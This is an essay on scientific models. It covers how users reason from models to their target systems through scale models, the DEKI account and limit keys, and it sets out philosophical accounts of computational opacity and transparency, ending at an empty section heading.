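# Transparency and Replicability in Scientific Models: What Opacity Does to Explanation and Inference

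## Models, target systems and what it means to explain

A scientific model is something scientists study in place of the part of the world they want to learn about, which is called the model's target system. The model can be an object, a set of equations, a computer program or a trained network. Climate scientists run programs because they have no second Earth to experiment on, and biologists breed fruit flies partly to learn about processes in people. Outsiders can easily check some models, such as a short set of equations they can rework by hand. Other models are much harder to check because their makers may keep the code private, or the program may be so large that even the people who wrote it cannot follow how it arrives at a result. Philosophers and working scientists disagree about how much this matters, and the answer depends largely on what they want the model for.

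### A car in a wind tunnel

The standard example of a scale model is a small wooden car in a wind tunnel. Carmakers test such models early in a design because, according to *External Aerodynamic Drag Coefficient Prediction of Full Scale Passenger Car* (2019), full-size tests are costly and slow. The wooden car matches the real car in shape but not in material, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses it to illustrate that every scale model is faithful only in some respects.

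The engineers use the model for surrogative reasoning, the philosopher Chris Swoyer's name for drawing conclusions about a target by studying a model of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* requires any theory of how models represent to allow for such reasoning. It takes two steps. First, the engineers put the model in the airstream and measure the drag, an ordinary experiment that gives them a fact about a piece of wood. Then they need a rule, or translation key, to turn that fact into a claim about a car.

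*An Aerodynamic Test Facility for Scale-Model Automobiles* (Mason, Beebe and Schenkel, 1973) describes a wind tunnel in which a 3/8-scale model in a 160 mph airstream is dynamically similar to the full-size car at 60 mph. At speeds well below that of sound, air flows in the same pattern around two bodies of the same shape if their Reynolds numbers match. The Reynolds number is speed times length divided by the kinematic viscosity of the air, so a model 3/8 as long needs air moving 8/3 as fast, and 60 × 8/3 = 160. Drag grows with the square of the speed and in proportion to frontal area. The faster air therefore multiplies the drag by (8/3)², the smaller area multiplies it by (3/8)², and the two cancel. In the same air, the drag on the model at 160 mph equals the drag on the real car at 60 mph, so the measured force does not need to be scaled up.

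Even with the right arithmetic, a scale model may match its target better in some respects than in others. *A Wind Tunnel Study Correlating the Aerodynamic Effect of Cooling Flows* (Christoffersen, Landström and Walker, 2010) compared a detailed scale model with the full-size vehicle. The two agreed only to a limited degree on absolute aerodynamic loads, fairly well on changes in drag and lift, and well on changes in pressure along the underbody and the rear. The model was therefore a decent guide to whether an alteration would help, but a poorer guide to how much drag the real car has. Learning this required measuring both the model and the full-size car.

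Contessa argues in *Scientific Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* that someone who interprets a model in terms of a target can draw inferences from one to the other that are valid but not sound. An engineer who read the car's absolute drag off the model would be following the interpretation correctly, but could still form a false belief about the car.

### Four kinds of computational model

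Wooden cars rarely cause arguments about transparency. Most of the arguments concern models that run on computers.

An equation-based simulation starts from the equations of an established theory, such as those for the motion of a fluid. These equations usually describe continuous change, which a digital computer cannot handle directly, so modelers divide space and time into small steps and the program computes an approximate solution step by step. Weather and galaxy simulations work this way.

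In an agent-based simulation, the modeler gives each individual a few local rules and the program applies them, with no overall equation governing the system. The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation (1971), in which squares of two colors on a chessboard each have a preference about the color of their neighbors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports that both strong and mild preferences led to fully segregated boards.

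A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by running the network on examples, the training data, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the network's errors. Scientists tend to use simulation when they already have theory and some understanding of causes, and machine learning when they have data but little of either. Some now combine the two, for instance by training a network to approximate the cloud processes that a climate simulation cannot resolve.

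A language model is a neural network, often with billions of weights, that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train most of these models further to make them useful as assistants. Scientists use language models as tools, for example to sort documents, and some also study them as stand-ins for human speakers or survey respondents. A language model used as a stand-in has a target system, just as the wooden car does.

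### Predicting and explaining

Suppose the wind-tunnel engineers have done both steps well and can predict the real car's drag at 60 mph. They may still be unable to explain it. An explanation, in the sense used here, says why something happens, and a description can be accurate and well supported without doing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species perfectly without explaining why the bird looks as it does.

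Carl Hempel, whose account set the terms of the modern debate, saw explanation and prediction as closely related. In his view, we explain an event by deducing it from true statements that include at least one law of nature, which shows that the event was to be expected. We can deduce Mars's future position from Newton's laws and its present position and velocity, and the same deduction both predicts and explains that position. But reasons to expect an event are easy to find, and they need not explain it. A falling barometer, for example, is an excellent reason to expect a storm but doesn't explain why the storm happens.

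James Woodward's alternative handles the barometer better. On his account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. Changing the air pressure over the region would change the weather, but forcing the barometer's needle down by hand would not. For the car, an explanation would identify the features on which drag depends and show how drag would change if, say, the rear window sloped more steeply. Bokulich (2017) applies this account to models in *Models and Explanation*, where a model counts as explanatory if it captures the target's pattern of dependence and its users can justify treating it as an adequate representation for their purpose. Other philosophers require more. Carl Craver, for example, holds that a model has to describe the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. He therefore denies that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations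 for the nerve impulse were explanatory, even though the two men could derive a great deal about neurons from them.

In practice, too, a model can be good at predicting without being good at explaining, or the reverse. Bokulich's example is the braided river, a river that splits into many shifting, interwoven channels. The best available tools for predicting what such a river will do are detailed simulations that solve the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions, but these are so complex that they give very little insight into why rivers braid. To explain braiding, geomorphologists turn to very simple grid models that leave out most of the physics and isolate a few processes. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), Shmueli found a widespread but mistaken presumption in statistics that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well.

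A how-possibly explanation describes what could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually explanation describes what does produce it. Schelling's chessboard shows that mild preferences could divide a city, but showing that they did divide Chicago requires evidence about Chicago. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, likewise distinguishes claims about possible explanations from claims about actual ones, and holds that models can supply evidence for either.

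The line between how-possibly and how-actually explanations has been in dispute since William Dray introduced the idea of a how-possibly explanation in the 1950s. Dray thought such an explanation was complete in itself because it answers a separate question, why we need not have been surprised by what happened. Robert Brandon, writing on evolutionary biology, thought an explanation moves along a continuum from how-possibly to how-actually as evidence for its assumptions comes in. Craver added that a how-actually explanation must be detailed. Bokulich rejects that requirement and makes a good case against it with the example of "tiger bush", vegetation that grows in regular stripes in dry regions such as southwest Niger, on many kinds of soil and with many kinds of plant. Scientists can be fairly confident of the mechanism when they describe it abstractly, but less so as they add detail. The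 abstract account is therefore the how-actually explanation, and the detailed accounts remain conjectures. Reinhard (2025), in *Elucidating and embedding*, uses research on the origins of life to further divide how-possibly explanations by their function.

### From assumptions to a reported result

Readers of a scientific paper usually see a number or a graph rather than the model itself. That number or graph comes at the end of a pipeline, the chain from data and assumptions through code and computation to a stated result. The engineers could, for example, replace the wind tunnel with a simulation of the airflow.

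A team modeling the airflow around a car first decides what to include, such as whether the wheels turn and whether the underbody is smooth. It may write down the decisions it argued about and omit the ones that seemed obvious. Next, the team turns the equations into an algorithm by dividing the space around the car into a grid. The grid can't capture eddies smaller than a cell, so the team replaces them with a simpler formula containing adjustable numbers, a step called parametrization. Theory does not always fix those numbers. Someone may have tried several values and kept the ones that gave sensible output, and a paper that reports the final values need not mention the rejected ones.

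Then a programmer writes the code, using various shortcuts and default settings, and a compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) prepares it for a particular computer. Even the choice of language, compiler or machine can change the results. The team runs the program, perhaps many times, and may discard runs that crashed or looked wrong. Finally, someone averages the output over a period of simulated time and reports a drag coefficient to three decimal places.

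A team that trains a neural network may fail to record which data it discarded, the random numbers that set the initial weights, how many training runs failed before one succeeded, or when it decided to stop. An unrecorded choice may be sensible, but an outsider who doesn't know about it can't judge or repeat it.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls the sources of a simulation's results "motley" for this reason. They include theory, but also coding tricks, approximations, hardware and a lot of laborious adjustment.

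### Verification and validation

Engineers and climate scientists divide the checking of a simulation into verification and validation. Verification means checking that the computation solves the intended model, which requires both that the program carries out the algorithm and that the output is close to what the equations imply. Modelers usually have no exact solution to compare the output with, which is often why they simulate, so they make the grid finer and check whether the output converges. Validation means checking that the model fits the target well enough for its purpose, mainly by comparing it with observations. These are also often scarce where a simulation would be most useful.

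Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss (2009) sharply distinguished whether the computer's answers are close enough to the true solutions from whether the equations represent the target. They regarded the first as a purely mathematical question and the second as one that arises for any model.

Winsberg doubts this, for reasons set out in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*. The equations in a simulation are rarely the ones scientists believe best describe the target. They are a compromise with what a computer can handle, so they seldom have strong empirical support of their own. Modelers also sometimes choose equations partly to cancel the errors that come from dividing space and time into discrete steps. Johannes Lenhard gives the example of the Arakawa operator, which is used in atmospheric modeling. When modelers have adjusted the equations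 and the method of calculation to fit each other by trial and error, a good match with observation supports the combination but is little evidence of whether the equations would work well with a different method.

Margaret Morrison has replied that Winsberg overstates the entanglement, and Winsberg's side does not deny that the distinction is useful in practice. The dispute is about how far to rely on it. If Winsberg is right about a given simulation, the published equations may not be enough to rebuild it, because part of the fit came from how the original team solved them.

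### What others can do with a model

Five terms cover what people other than the makers might have or do:

- Access is being permitted and able to obtain a model's code, data, settings or weights.
- Intelligibility is being able to understand why the model gives the results it gives, once access is granted.
- Reproduction is running the same code on the same inputs and getting the same result.
- Replication is getting the result from a new implementation, built independently from the model's description.
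- Modification is changing a model's parameters or structure to see how its results change.

Transparency is access and intelligibility together, to the degree that a stated purpose needs, and opacity is the lack of it.

The claim under examination ties these abilities to two things scientists want from surrogative reasoning: explanations and conclusions they can rely on. According to the claim, unless people other than a model's makers can inspect, rebuild and change it, the model cannot explain its target and nobody should rely on what it indicates about that target.

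## How knowledge of a model becomes knowledge of its target

The second step was easy for the engineers with the wooden car. Two scaling factors canceled, so the drag they measured on the model was also the drag on the real car. The step is harder for shipbuilders who tow a small hull through a tank. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, describe a builder who has to choose an engine for an ocean liner and has a 1:100 model of it. Multiplying the resistance measured on the model by 100 gives the wrong resistance for the liner.

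The British engineer William Froude worked out a better method in the nineteenth century. He treated a ship's resistance as the sum of two parts, friction along the hull and wave-making resistance. To study friction, he towed planks of different lengths and finishes through a tank and fitted a formula to the results. A builder who follows his method measures the model's total resistance, then subtracts the friction calculated from the formula to find the wave-making part.

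The model and the ship make the same pattern of waves when their speeds are proportional to the square roots of their lengths. A 1:100 model of a ship that sails at 20 knots should therefore move at 2 knots. At those speeds, the wave-making resistance is proportional to the amount of water each hull displaces. The ship displaces 100³, or a million, times as much water as the model, so one newton of wave-making resistance in the tank corresponds to a million newtons at sea. The builder then adds the ship's friction, which also comes from the formula. Multiplying by 100 instead would underestimate the ship's wave-making resistance by a factor of 10,000, however carefully the model had been measured.

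### Reading an economy off a water machine

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call their general account of such reasoning DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. In *The Turn of the Valve* (2017), they explain it with the Phillips-Newlyn machine, which dates from around 1950 and models an economy with water flowing through tanks, pipes and valves.

Their story is set in the central bank of Guatemala in 1953. The American company Wrigley's has announced it will stop buying Guatemalan chicle gum in protest against a land reform, and the bank's economists want to know what the lost exports will do to the economy. They adjust the machine to the country's conditions, let the water settle, and close the valve marked "exports". The flow marked "income" starts to fall. Water rises in the tank marked "surplus balances", and the graph marked "interest rates" drops.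 The bank did buy one of these machines, but no public record shows how the bank used it, so the story is only an illustration.

The Phillips machine needs an interpretation before it can represent an economy. An interpretation pairs features of the hardware with features of an economy and sets the scales. Phillips, for instance, let one cubic inch of water stand for a hundred tons of a commodity. With a different interpretation, the same pipes could model students moving through schools and universities. Users can also extend an interpretation later. The machine often leaked, and economists eventually interpreted the leaks as money escaping into the black economy. Once interpreted, the machine is a model of an economy, but not yet of a particular one such as Guatemala's.

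**Denotation** makes the machine a model of Guatemala's economy. The economists take the machine to stand for that economy and particular tanks to stand for particular parts of it. They can do this more or less by saying so, and they learn nothing about Guatemala from it.

**Exemplification** picks out the features that matter. Frigg and Nguyen compare a model to a sample card in a paint shop. The card has a color, a shape and a weight, but the customer uses it only to learn about the color. Similarly, the machine exemplifies the fall in income and the fall in interest rates. It doesn't exemplify the action of its pump, even though nothing would flow without one, because the pump corresponds to nothing in the economy. Users must also have access to the feature. A sample card too small to see does not exemplify red. Nobody can see the flow through a small plastic pipe in the machine, and that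 flow plays no part in what the economists learn. If a program is so opaque that nobody can find a feature inside it, the program can't exemplify that feature, although it can still exemplify its final output.

**Keying up** converts what the machine exemplifies into claims the economists are prepared to make about Guatemala. The machine had a known margin of error, so Frigg and Nguyen suppose that the economists widened each figure by 4% in both directions. If the machine showed an interest rate of 5%, they would claim only that Guatemala's rate would be between 4.8% and 5.2%. A more cautious key would keep only the direction of the change. The interpretation turns water into the income and interest rates of a model economy, and the key turns those into claims about a real country.

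**Imputation** is the last step, in which the economists assert that Guatemala has the feature they derived using the key. Frigg and Nguyen deliberately allow for this assertion to be false, because a model can misrepresent Guatemala's economy and still be a model of it.

The philosophers Jared Millson and Mark Risjord objected that DEKI provides no way to distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Frigg and Nguyen (2022) reject this criticism in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification*. Their defense depends on a distinction that, according to Sartori's *Smugglers of reference*, is much like Contessa's between valid and sound inferences. The model, its interpretation and its key determine whether the user has read the model properly, but the economists need evidence from outside the model to find out whether Guatemala's interest rate will fall.

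That is a reasonable definition of representation, but under it economists could follow all four steps correctly and still have no good reason to believe their conclusion. DEKI specifies where a key is needed, and anyone who wants to use the model to explain something, or to rely on its results, still has to show that the key is a good one.

### When an idealized result carries over

Physicists often have much better keys than a flat 4%. Many of their models give a system an extreme feature, such as a frictionless surface. Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, call the rule for such a model a limit key. If a real system behaves more and more like the model as its friction approaches zero, then someone who knows that the real friction is small can apply the model's result to the system, at least approximately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits an earlier version of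 the idea to Laymon, who required that the behavior of the real system approach that of the ideal one as their properties converge.

One example is the ideal pendulum, a point mass on a weightless string that swings without friction through a very small angle. Its period, the time for one full swing there and back, is 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-meter pendulum with g at 9.81 m/s², the period is 2.006 seconds.

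The formula is approximate because its derivation replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, measured in radians. The force that pulls the weight back toward the middle is actually proportional to the sine. At 10 degrees the sine is only 0.5% smaller than the angle, so the error is small. At 60 degrees it is 17% smaller, so the real force is weaker than the model's and a real swing takes noticeably longer than the formula predicts. The exact period is the ideal one multiplied by 1 plus a series of corrections, the first and largest of which is θ²/16, where θ is the amplitude, the greatest angle the string makes with the vertical.

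| Amplitude | First correction (θ²/16) | Corrected period, 1 m pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% | 2.007 s |
| 10° | 0.19% | 2.010 s |
| 23° | 1.0% | 2.026 s |
| 60° | 6.9% | 2.144 s |

At 60 degrees the remaining corrections raise the total to about 7.3%, for a period of 2.153 seconds.

A user who knows all this can decide in advance when to use the simple formula. To keep the error below 1%, θ²/16 must be less than 0.01, so the amplitude must be less than 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. Whether a given error is acceptable depends on the job. When a pendulum swings 10 degrees each way, the error is 0.19%. That hardly matters to someone timing a few swings by hand, but a clock designed with the simple formula would lose nearly three minutes a day.

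Limit keys fail when the limit is singular, meaning that the system at the limit behaves differently from systems very close to it. For example, the same pendulum swings forever without friction but eventually stops if there is any friction at all. So a user can carry over the ideal pendulum's period to a real pendulum with light friction, but not its endless swinging. A model can therefore have a good key for one feature and none for another. Singular limits also appear in the physics of phase transitions, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about how to interpret them.

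Suppose that a user has only the output. A program reports that a one-meter pendulum has a period of 2.006 seconds, and its makers don't reveal the formula or the assumption behind it. Someone who applies this figure to a pendulum swinging at 60 degrees will be wrong by about 0.15 seconds on every swing. They can detect the error with a stopwatch but can't tell from it whether the cause is the amplitude, the air, a heavy string or a bug. If the program lets the user change L and g, the user can learn how the period depends on length and gravity, but no choice of values will show that amplitude matters, because the formula doesn't contain θ. To learn that from the model, someone has to see the assumption or redo the derivation without it.

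The user could instead time many pendulums at many amplitudes and record how far off the program is each time. The resulting table would be a usable key. It would cover only the conditions tested and wouldn't explain why wide swings take longer, but within those conditions it would give the user good reason to trust a corrected figure. This suggests that hiding a model's assumptions may do more damage to explanation than to trust.

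### Rival accounts of representation

Plenty of philosophers reject DEKI, so an argument about opacity that worked only on DEKI would not be worth much.

Ronald Giere and Michael Weisberg explain representation in terms of similarity: the user of a model proposes that it resembles its target in certain respects and to a certain degree. This fits the shape of the wooden car very well. Nguyen and Frigg object that people also learn from representations that don't resemble what they represent. Litmus paper turns red in acid, for example, but redness is nothing like acidity. The towing tank is a harder case for their objection than they allow, because Froude's method works by making two wave patterns alike. Still, the factor of a million comes from the rule about displacement, not from that likeness. Opacity matters on the similarity view too, because someone who says that a model resembles its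 target in some respect has to know what the model is like in that respect.

Inferentialists start from what people do with models. Mauricio Suárez holds that a model represents a target if it points to the target and allows competent, informed users to draw specific inferences about it. He declines to explain further why the inferences are possible. Contessa complains that this makes drawing conclusions from a model as mysterious as "soothsaying or divination".

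Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, try to explain what justifies inferences from a model to its target. On their account, a model represents a target if scientists can draw justified conclusions from it that answer questions about the target. To draw such conclusions from the predator-prey equations of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, biologists have to establish that it is plausible to read the symbols as births, deaths and predation, show that the result follows from the equations, obtain measurements, and check that no known fact overturns the conclusion or undercuts its support.

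Khalifa and colleagues treat these as achievements of a scientific community. Scientists might establish that a model has a certain consequence by publishing the derivation, putting it through peer review and arguing about it. An individual's justification depends on the community having done this. Of the accounts discussed here, this one comes closest to claiming that people other than a model's makers must be able to examine it. It doesn't settle how many people must be able to, or how closely, so a few trusted reviewers with access to the code might be enough.

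Sartori replies that this account still relies on denotation, since nobody can draw a conclusion about a target without first specifying what the model is a model of. That seems right, but it has little bearing on opacity, because it is easy to specify what a secret program is a model of.

Tarja Knuuttila's artifactual account focuses on how models are constructed rather than on how they represent. In her account, people build a model to answer a question, and they learn from it by building and manipulating it. Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, stresses that a model's materials and mathematics affect what people can learn from it. Volterra wanted to bring the methods of physics into biology long before he wrote his predator-prey equations. Calculus suits quantities that change continuously, so he assumed that fish populations did, although fish come in whole numbers.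 Scientists who later rebuilt the model to represent each animal separately could study local encounters between predators and prey, which his equations leave out.

Knuuttila (2017), in *Imagination extended and embedded*, criticized philosophers who locate a mathematical model in the scientist's imagination. Scientists can share equations and programs, but they can't inspect one another's mental pictures. She later added that nobody can picture the workings of many computational models, which is one of the main reasons scientists need them. Her account therefore only partly supports defenders of transparency. It makes the actual code, and the freedom to alter it, very important, because a published description leaves out some of what makes the model work. But it doesn't require anyone to follow the computation in their head.

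### Where do keys come from?

Working scientists rarely write down anything like a key, so philosophers may seem to have invented the requirement. Nguyen and Frigg concede that a philosophical account can only show that a key is needed, and that the model's users have to supply it.

Even in simple mechanics, nobody can fully prove that a model's result holds for its target. Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a film stunt in which a car jumps over a half-open drawbridge. The planner models the car as a sphere flying through a vacuum. They report that one can prove mathematically that the real path approaches the model's path as air resistance goes to zero. But the model also treats the car as a sphere and the leaves of the bridge as perfect planes, and no scientist knows enough to prove the same thing for every idealization. In practice, people with experience of forces and moving objects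 judge that the result will be close enough, and the long success of such models suggests that they are often right.

So it would be unreasonable to demand a written key, but it is still reasonable to ask for grounds, which experience with many similar cases can supply. However, when a key is unstated, someone can choose a convenient one afterward. In the Lotka-Volterra model, anything that kills both predators and prey, such as fishing, raises the proportion of prey. This fits the Adriatic, where fishing fell during the First World War and the proportion of predators rose. Sartori endorses Nguyen's suggestion of a key that weakens the result to the claim that fishing makes the proportion of prey more susceptible to rising. This is sensible, since real seas are more complicated than two equations. But if someone adopted such a key only after finding a sea where the proportion failed to rise,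 it would merely protect the model from the evidence. Outsiders can check for this only if they know which key the modelers used and when they chose it.

A deeper problem, according to Knuuttila, is that DEKI "assumes too much to be known", because anyone who can translate a model's features into a target's features must already know a lot about the target. If scientists need to understand the target before they can use the model, it is unclear what the model is for.

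Modelers usually need to know something other than the answer they are looking for. To use the pendulum's limit key, one needs the amplitude and the law of the restoring force, but not the period. Froude used planks to learn about friction in general, and a builder could then apply what he learned to a liner whose resistance nobody had measured. In her account of justification, Knuuttila similarly says that part of the support for a model comes from the established theory and methods used to build it. The rest comes from comparing it with other models, experiments and observations, a process she describes as usually inconclusive.

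This answers the charge of circularity, but it also shows that keys differ greatly in quality. The user of a pendulum formula can calculate the error to a fraction of a percent. The Guatemalan economists have a 4% margin, and it isn't clear what the margin covers. If it measures how closely the water follows the economists' equations, it is a matter of verification and gives no reason to think that the equations fit Guatemala. Some models have even less evidence connecting them to their targets. Whether trained networks are among these is part of the debate over whether machine-learning models represent anything. In that debate, Emily Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

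### The argument from opacity

Set out as an argument, the claim that an opaque model can't explain its target has four premises:

1. To explain a feature of a target with a model, a user must know which parts of the model produce the corresponding result.
2. The user must also have grounds for a key that carries those parts over to the target.
3. Neither of these is possible unless people other than the makers can inspect, rebuild and change the model.
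4. An opaque pipeline does not allow other people to do this.

Therefore, a model with an opaque pipeline does not explain its target.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If a model with an opaque pipeline explains its target, then by premise 1 its user knows which parts produce the result, and by premise 3 other people must be able to inspect, rebuild and change the model. But premise 4 rules that out, so no such model explains its target if the premises are true.

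This proof does not use premise 2. Grounds for a key would have led to the same contradiction, so the argument has two separate routes to its conclusion. A critic who shows that explanation doesn't require knowledge of the model's parts must still answer the route through the key. But both routes rely on premises 3 and 4, so a successful objection to either premise would defeat the whole argument.

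Premise 1 looks attractive to anyone who agrees with Woodward that explanations show what an outcome depends on. Someone who thinks, as Hempel did, that deducing the outcome from a law is enough to explain it may not see why the user needs to know more about the model.

Premise 3 is the most ambitious. A physicist working alone could derive the pendulum's period, test the correction with a stopwatch and understand why wide swings take longer. She would seem to have an explanation even if nobody else ever saw her notes. A defender could reply that science needs explanations that a community has checked, and the account of Khalifa and colleagues would support that reply. The premise also requires the ability to inspect, change and rebuild a model, so it would be false if the first two were enough.

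Whether premise 4 is true depends on the kind of opacity. If a company keeps its code secret, outsiders can't inspect it. But a huge program may be opaque only because nobody understands it, even though anyone can download, run and alter it. The word "inspect" also has to mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4. If it means reading the code in one and understanding it in the other, the argument is invalid.

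A parallel argument concerns trust:

1. A user should rely on a model's result about a target only if the user has grounds to believe that the pipeline computed the result correctly.
2. The user should also have grounds for a key that turns the result into a claim about the target.
3. Neither kind of grounds is available unless people other than the makers can inspect, rebuild and change the model.
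4. An opaque pipeline does not allow other people to do this.

Therefore, users should not rely on what a model with an opaque pipeline indicates about its target.

This argument has the same form, so it is also valid, but it requires the user to know less. The user needs only grounds to believe that the result is correct, and can have them without knowing which parts of the model produced it. Computational reliabilists therefore reject premise 3 of this version, arguing that a process that usually gives trustworthy results can justify a result that nobody can trace. The person who timed the pendulums was in much the same position, because they had good evidence of how far to trust the program at each amplitude but did not know why its errors grew.

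## What makes a model opaque

Someone using the sealed pendulum program couldn't tell why it went wrong for wide swings, because its makers kept the formula secret. A climate scientist can be equally puzzled by a program whose code she is free to read in full. Philosophers call both programs opaque. The fourth premise of both arguments is that an opaque pipeline keeps other people from inspecting, rebuilding and changing a model. Whether that is true depends on the kind of opacity.

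Most philosophical work on opacity began with programs like the climate scientist's. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) traces this work to the philosopher Paul Humphreys and shows the problems with each definition of opacity.

### Steps that nobody can know

In 2004, Humphreys called computer simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps between the starting state and the final one. In 2009, he defined opacity more generally, calling a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could never know them all. A short program is opaque to a student only until she reads it, but a large simulation is essentially opaque to her because no amount of study would let her know every step.

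Beisbart shows that Humphreys's definition of opacity doesn't settle even what looks like a clear case, such as a program that adds up a billion rainfall readings, with its code and data published. A person checking one addition per second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years. Applying the definition requires deciding which elements of the program are relevant, and the program turns out not to be opaque whether these are large chunks or single additions. Large chunks, such as the total for each year, clearly matter, but the program can print them and anyone can know them. There are too many single additions to know, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to know the 400-millionth. Humphreys himself thought that ignoring some details can improve understanding, and he compared simulations to scientific instruments, which people use without knowing much about how they work.

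Relevance can't be left to each user to decide, because a process would then stop being opaque to anybody who took no interest in it. It is also unclear whether knowing a step means knowing that it occurred, knowing its result, or knowing whether that result was correct.

This dilemma is a bigger problem for Humphreys's wording than for his idea. A single wrong addition makes the total wrong, so every addition is relevant to whether the total is correct, even if none helps anyone understand it.

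### Steps that nobody can check

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) developed the definition in roughly that direction. They treated a computation as a justification, a long argument from the model's assumptions and starting conditions to its outcome. The computation is opaque to people who don't have access to all of its steps and can't survey them. They took the idea of surveying from Thomas Tymoczko's discussion of the four-color theorem, the theorem that four colors are enough for any map. The proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, which no mathematician could do by hand in a reasonable time.

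This avoids the dilemma, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however one divides it up. The rainfall program is therefore opaque. But Beisbart objects that the definition mostly restates the problem of verification, which modelers already tackle by running their programs on problems with known answers.

He also thinks the definition is too narrow, and asks readers to imagine a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at some step and what the values of all the variables were one step earlier. She may still not understand the simulation, because she may not grasp which of those earlier values made the variable rise, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

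A much smaller calculation shows the same gap. It takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, report that ten rounds starting from 0.51 give about 0.530, while ten rounds starting from 0.52 give about 0.996. Anyone can check both results by hand, so neither calculation is opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense, but few people could guess the second result from the first. By contrast, the rainfall program can't be checked by hand, but it's easy to see that raising one reading by 3 millimeters would raise the total by the same amount.

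### Difficulty in understanding why

Beisbart therefore calls the use of a method opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose.

His example is a result from the British climate model HadCM3, in which the global average sea level rises by 0.44 meters between 1990 and 2100. Nobody could know the explanation of this figure in terms of the computer's electrical events or individual calculations. But scientists can know the explanation in terms of the model: the simulated climate began in a certain state and followed certain equations, which the program solved well enough.

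Understanding the figure is harder. Beisbart follows the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that a person who understands why something happened can also reason about similar cases. Here, that means working out how much the sea would have risen if the model had represented clouds differently, or what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 meters. No scientist can do this directly, because the equations are too hard to solve by hand.

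Beisbart accepts that changing the program and running it again helps scientists understand a model, but says this takes too much computing time to make the model transparent. He cites a test in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, a single run from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. On his view, a model might therefore become less opaque as computers get faster. That seems acceptable if opacity is a matter of degree, as Beisbart says it is. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro 2020) argues that opacity in Humphreys's sense also comes in degrees.

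Beisbart's definition also has a gap, because it leaves out secrecy. It defines opacity by how hard the outcome is to understand for scientists who have built the program and just run it for the first time. These scientists already know its variables, its equations and how the code implements them. By this standard the sealed pendulum program is hardly opaque, since its makers understand it perfectly well. The definition still suits Beisbart's purpose of comparing methods.

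### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell (2016), writing about machine learning, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret. The people looking at it may lack the skill to read code. Or the algorithm may be so complex that even skilled people with access to it can't follow how it reaches its results. Disclosure deals with secrecy and training deals with lack of skill, but neither is enough to deal with complexity. Burrell attributed this third kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimization in very many dimensions and the way people reason.

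There is some disagreement about whether the third source is a limitation of people. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from people's limitations and wouldn't be affected by changes in those limitations. For the argument about transparency, this disagreement matters less than the fact that this kind of opacity remains after publication.

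Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what people may still not know about a system when neither secrecy nor lack of skill stands in their way. Her opening example comes from the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second and software discards all but 100 of them. Physicists on one of the collider's experiments were considering a neural network for the sorting. It would be faster than the existing software, but nobody would be able to reconstruct why it kept one collision and discarded another. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare", understandably, since they can't study a collision once the software has discarded it.

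Creel distinguishes three things that people might know about such a system:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, in the sense of the general rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

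People can have one kind of transparency without the others. Anyone can state the rainfall program's algorithm, which is to start at zero and add each reading in turn. Suppose that every reading is exactly 1 millimeter and the programmer stored the running total in the common 32-bit floating-point format. The correct total is a billion, but the program's total would stop at 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number and the computer rounds back down. Someone who knew the algorithm but had not thought about the number format would have functional transparency without structural transparency, and would trust a total about 98% too low.

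Errors like this occur in real science. Creel describes how researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had not noticed.

Creel's example for run transparency is telescopes carried by balloons. Cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. She also discusses an object-recognition network trained by Google researchers. When they generated pictures of the features it used to recognize dumbbells, the pictures included arms, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting the weights. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it exposed a feature of the training data. It could equally count as a gain in functional transparency because it revealed part of the rule the network had learned, so her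 categories are harder to separate for trained networks than for ordinary programs.

They still help locate the collider physicists' problem. With the network's weights, the physicists could trace one collision through the arithmetic from start to finish. They would also know the procedure that trained the network. But they would lack functional transparency, because they would have no usable statement of the rule that the training produced.

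### How a network learns and what it learns

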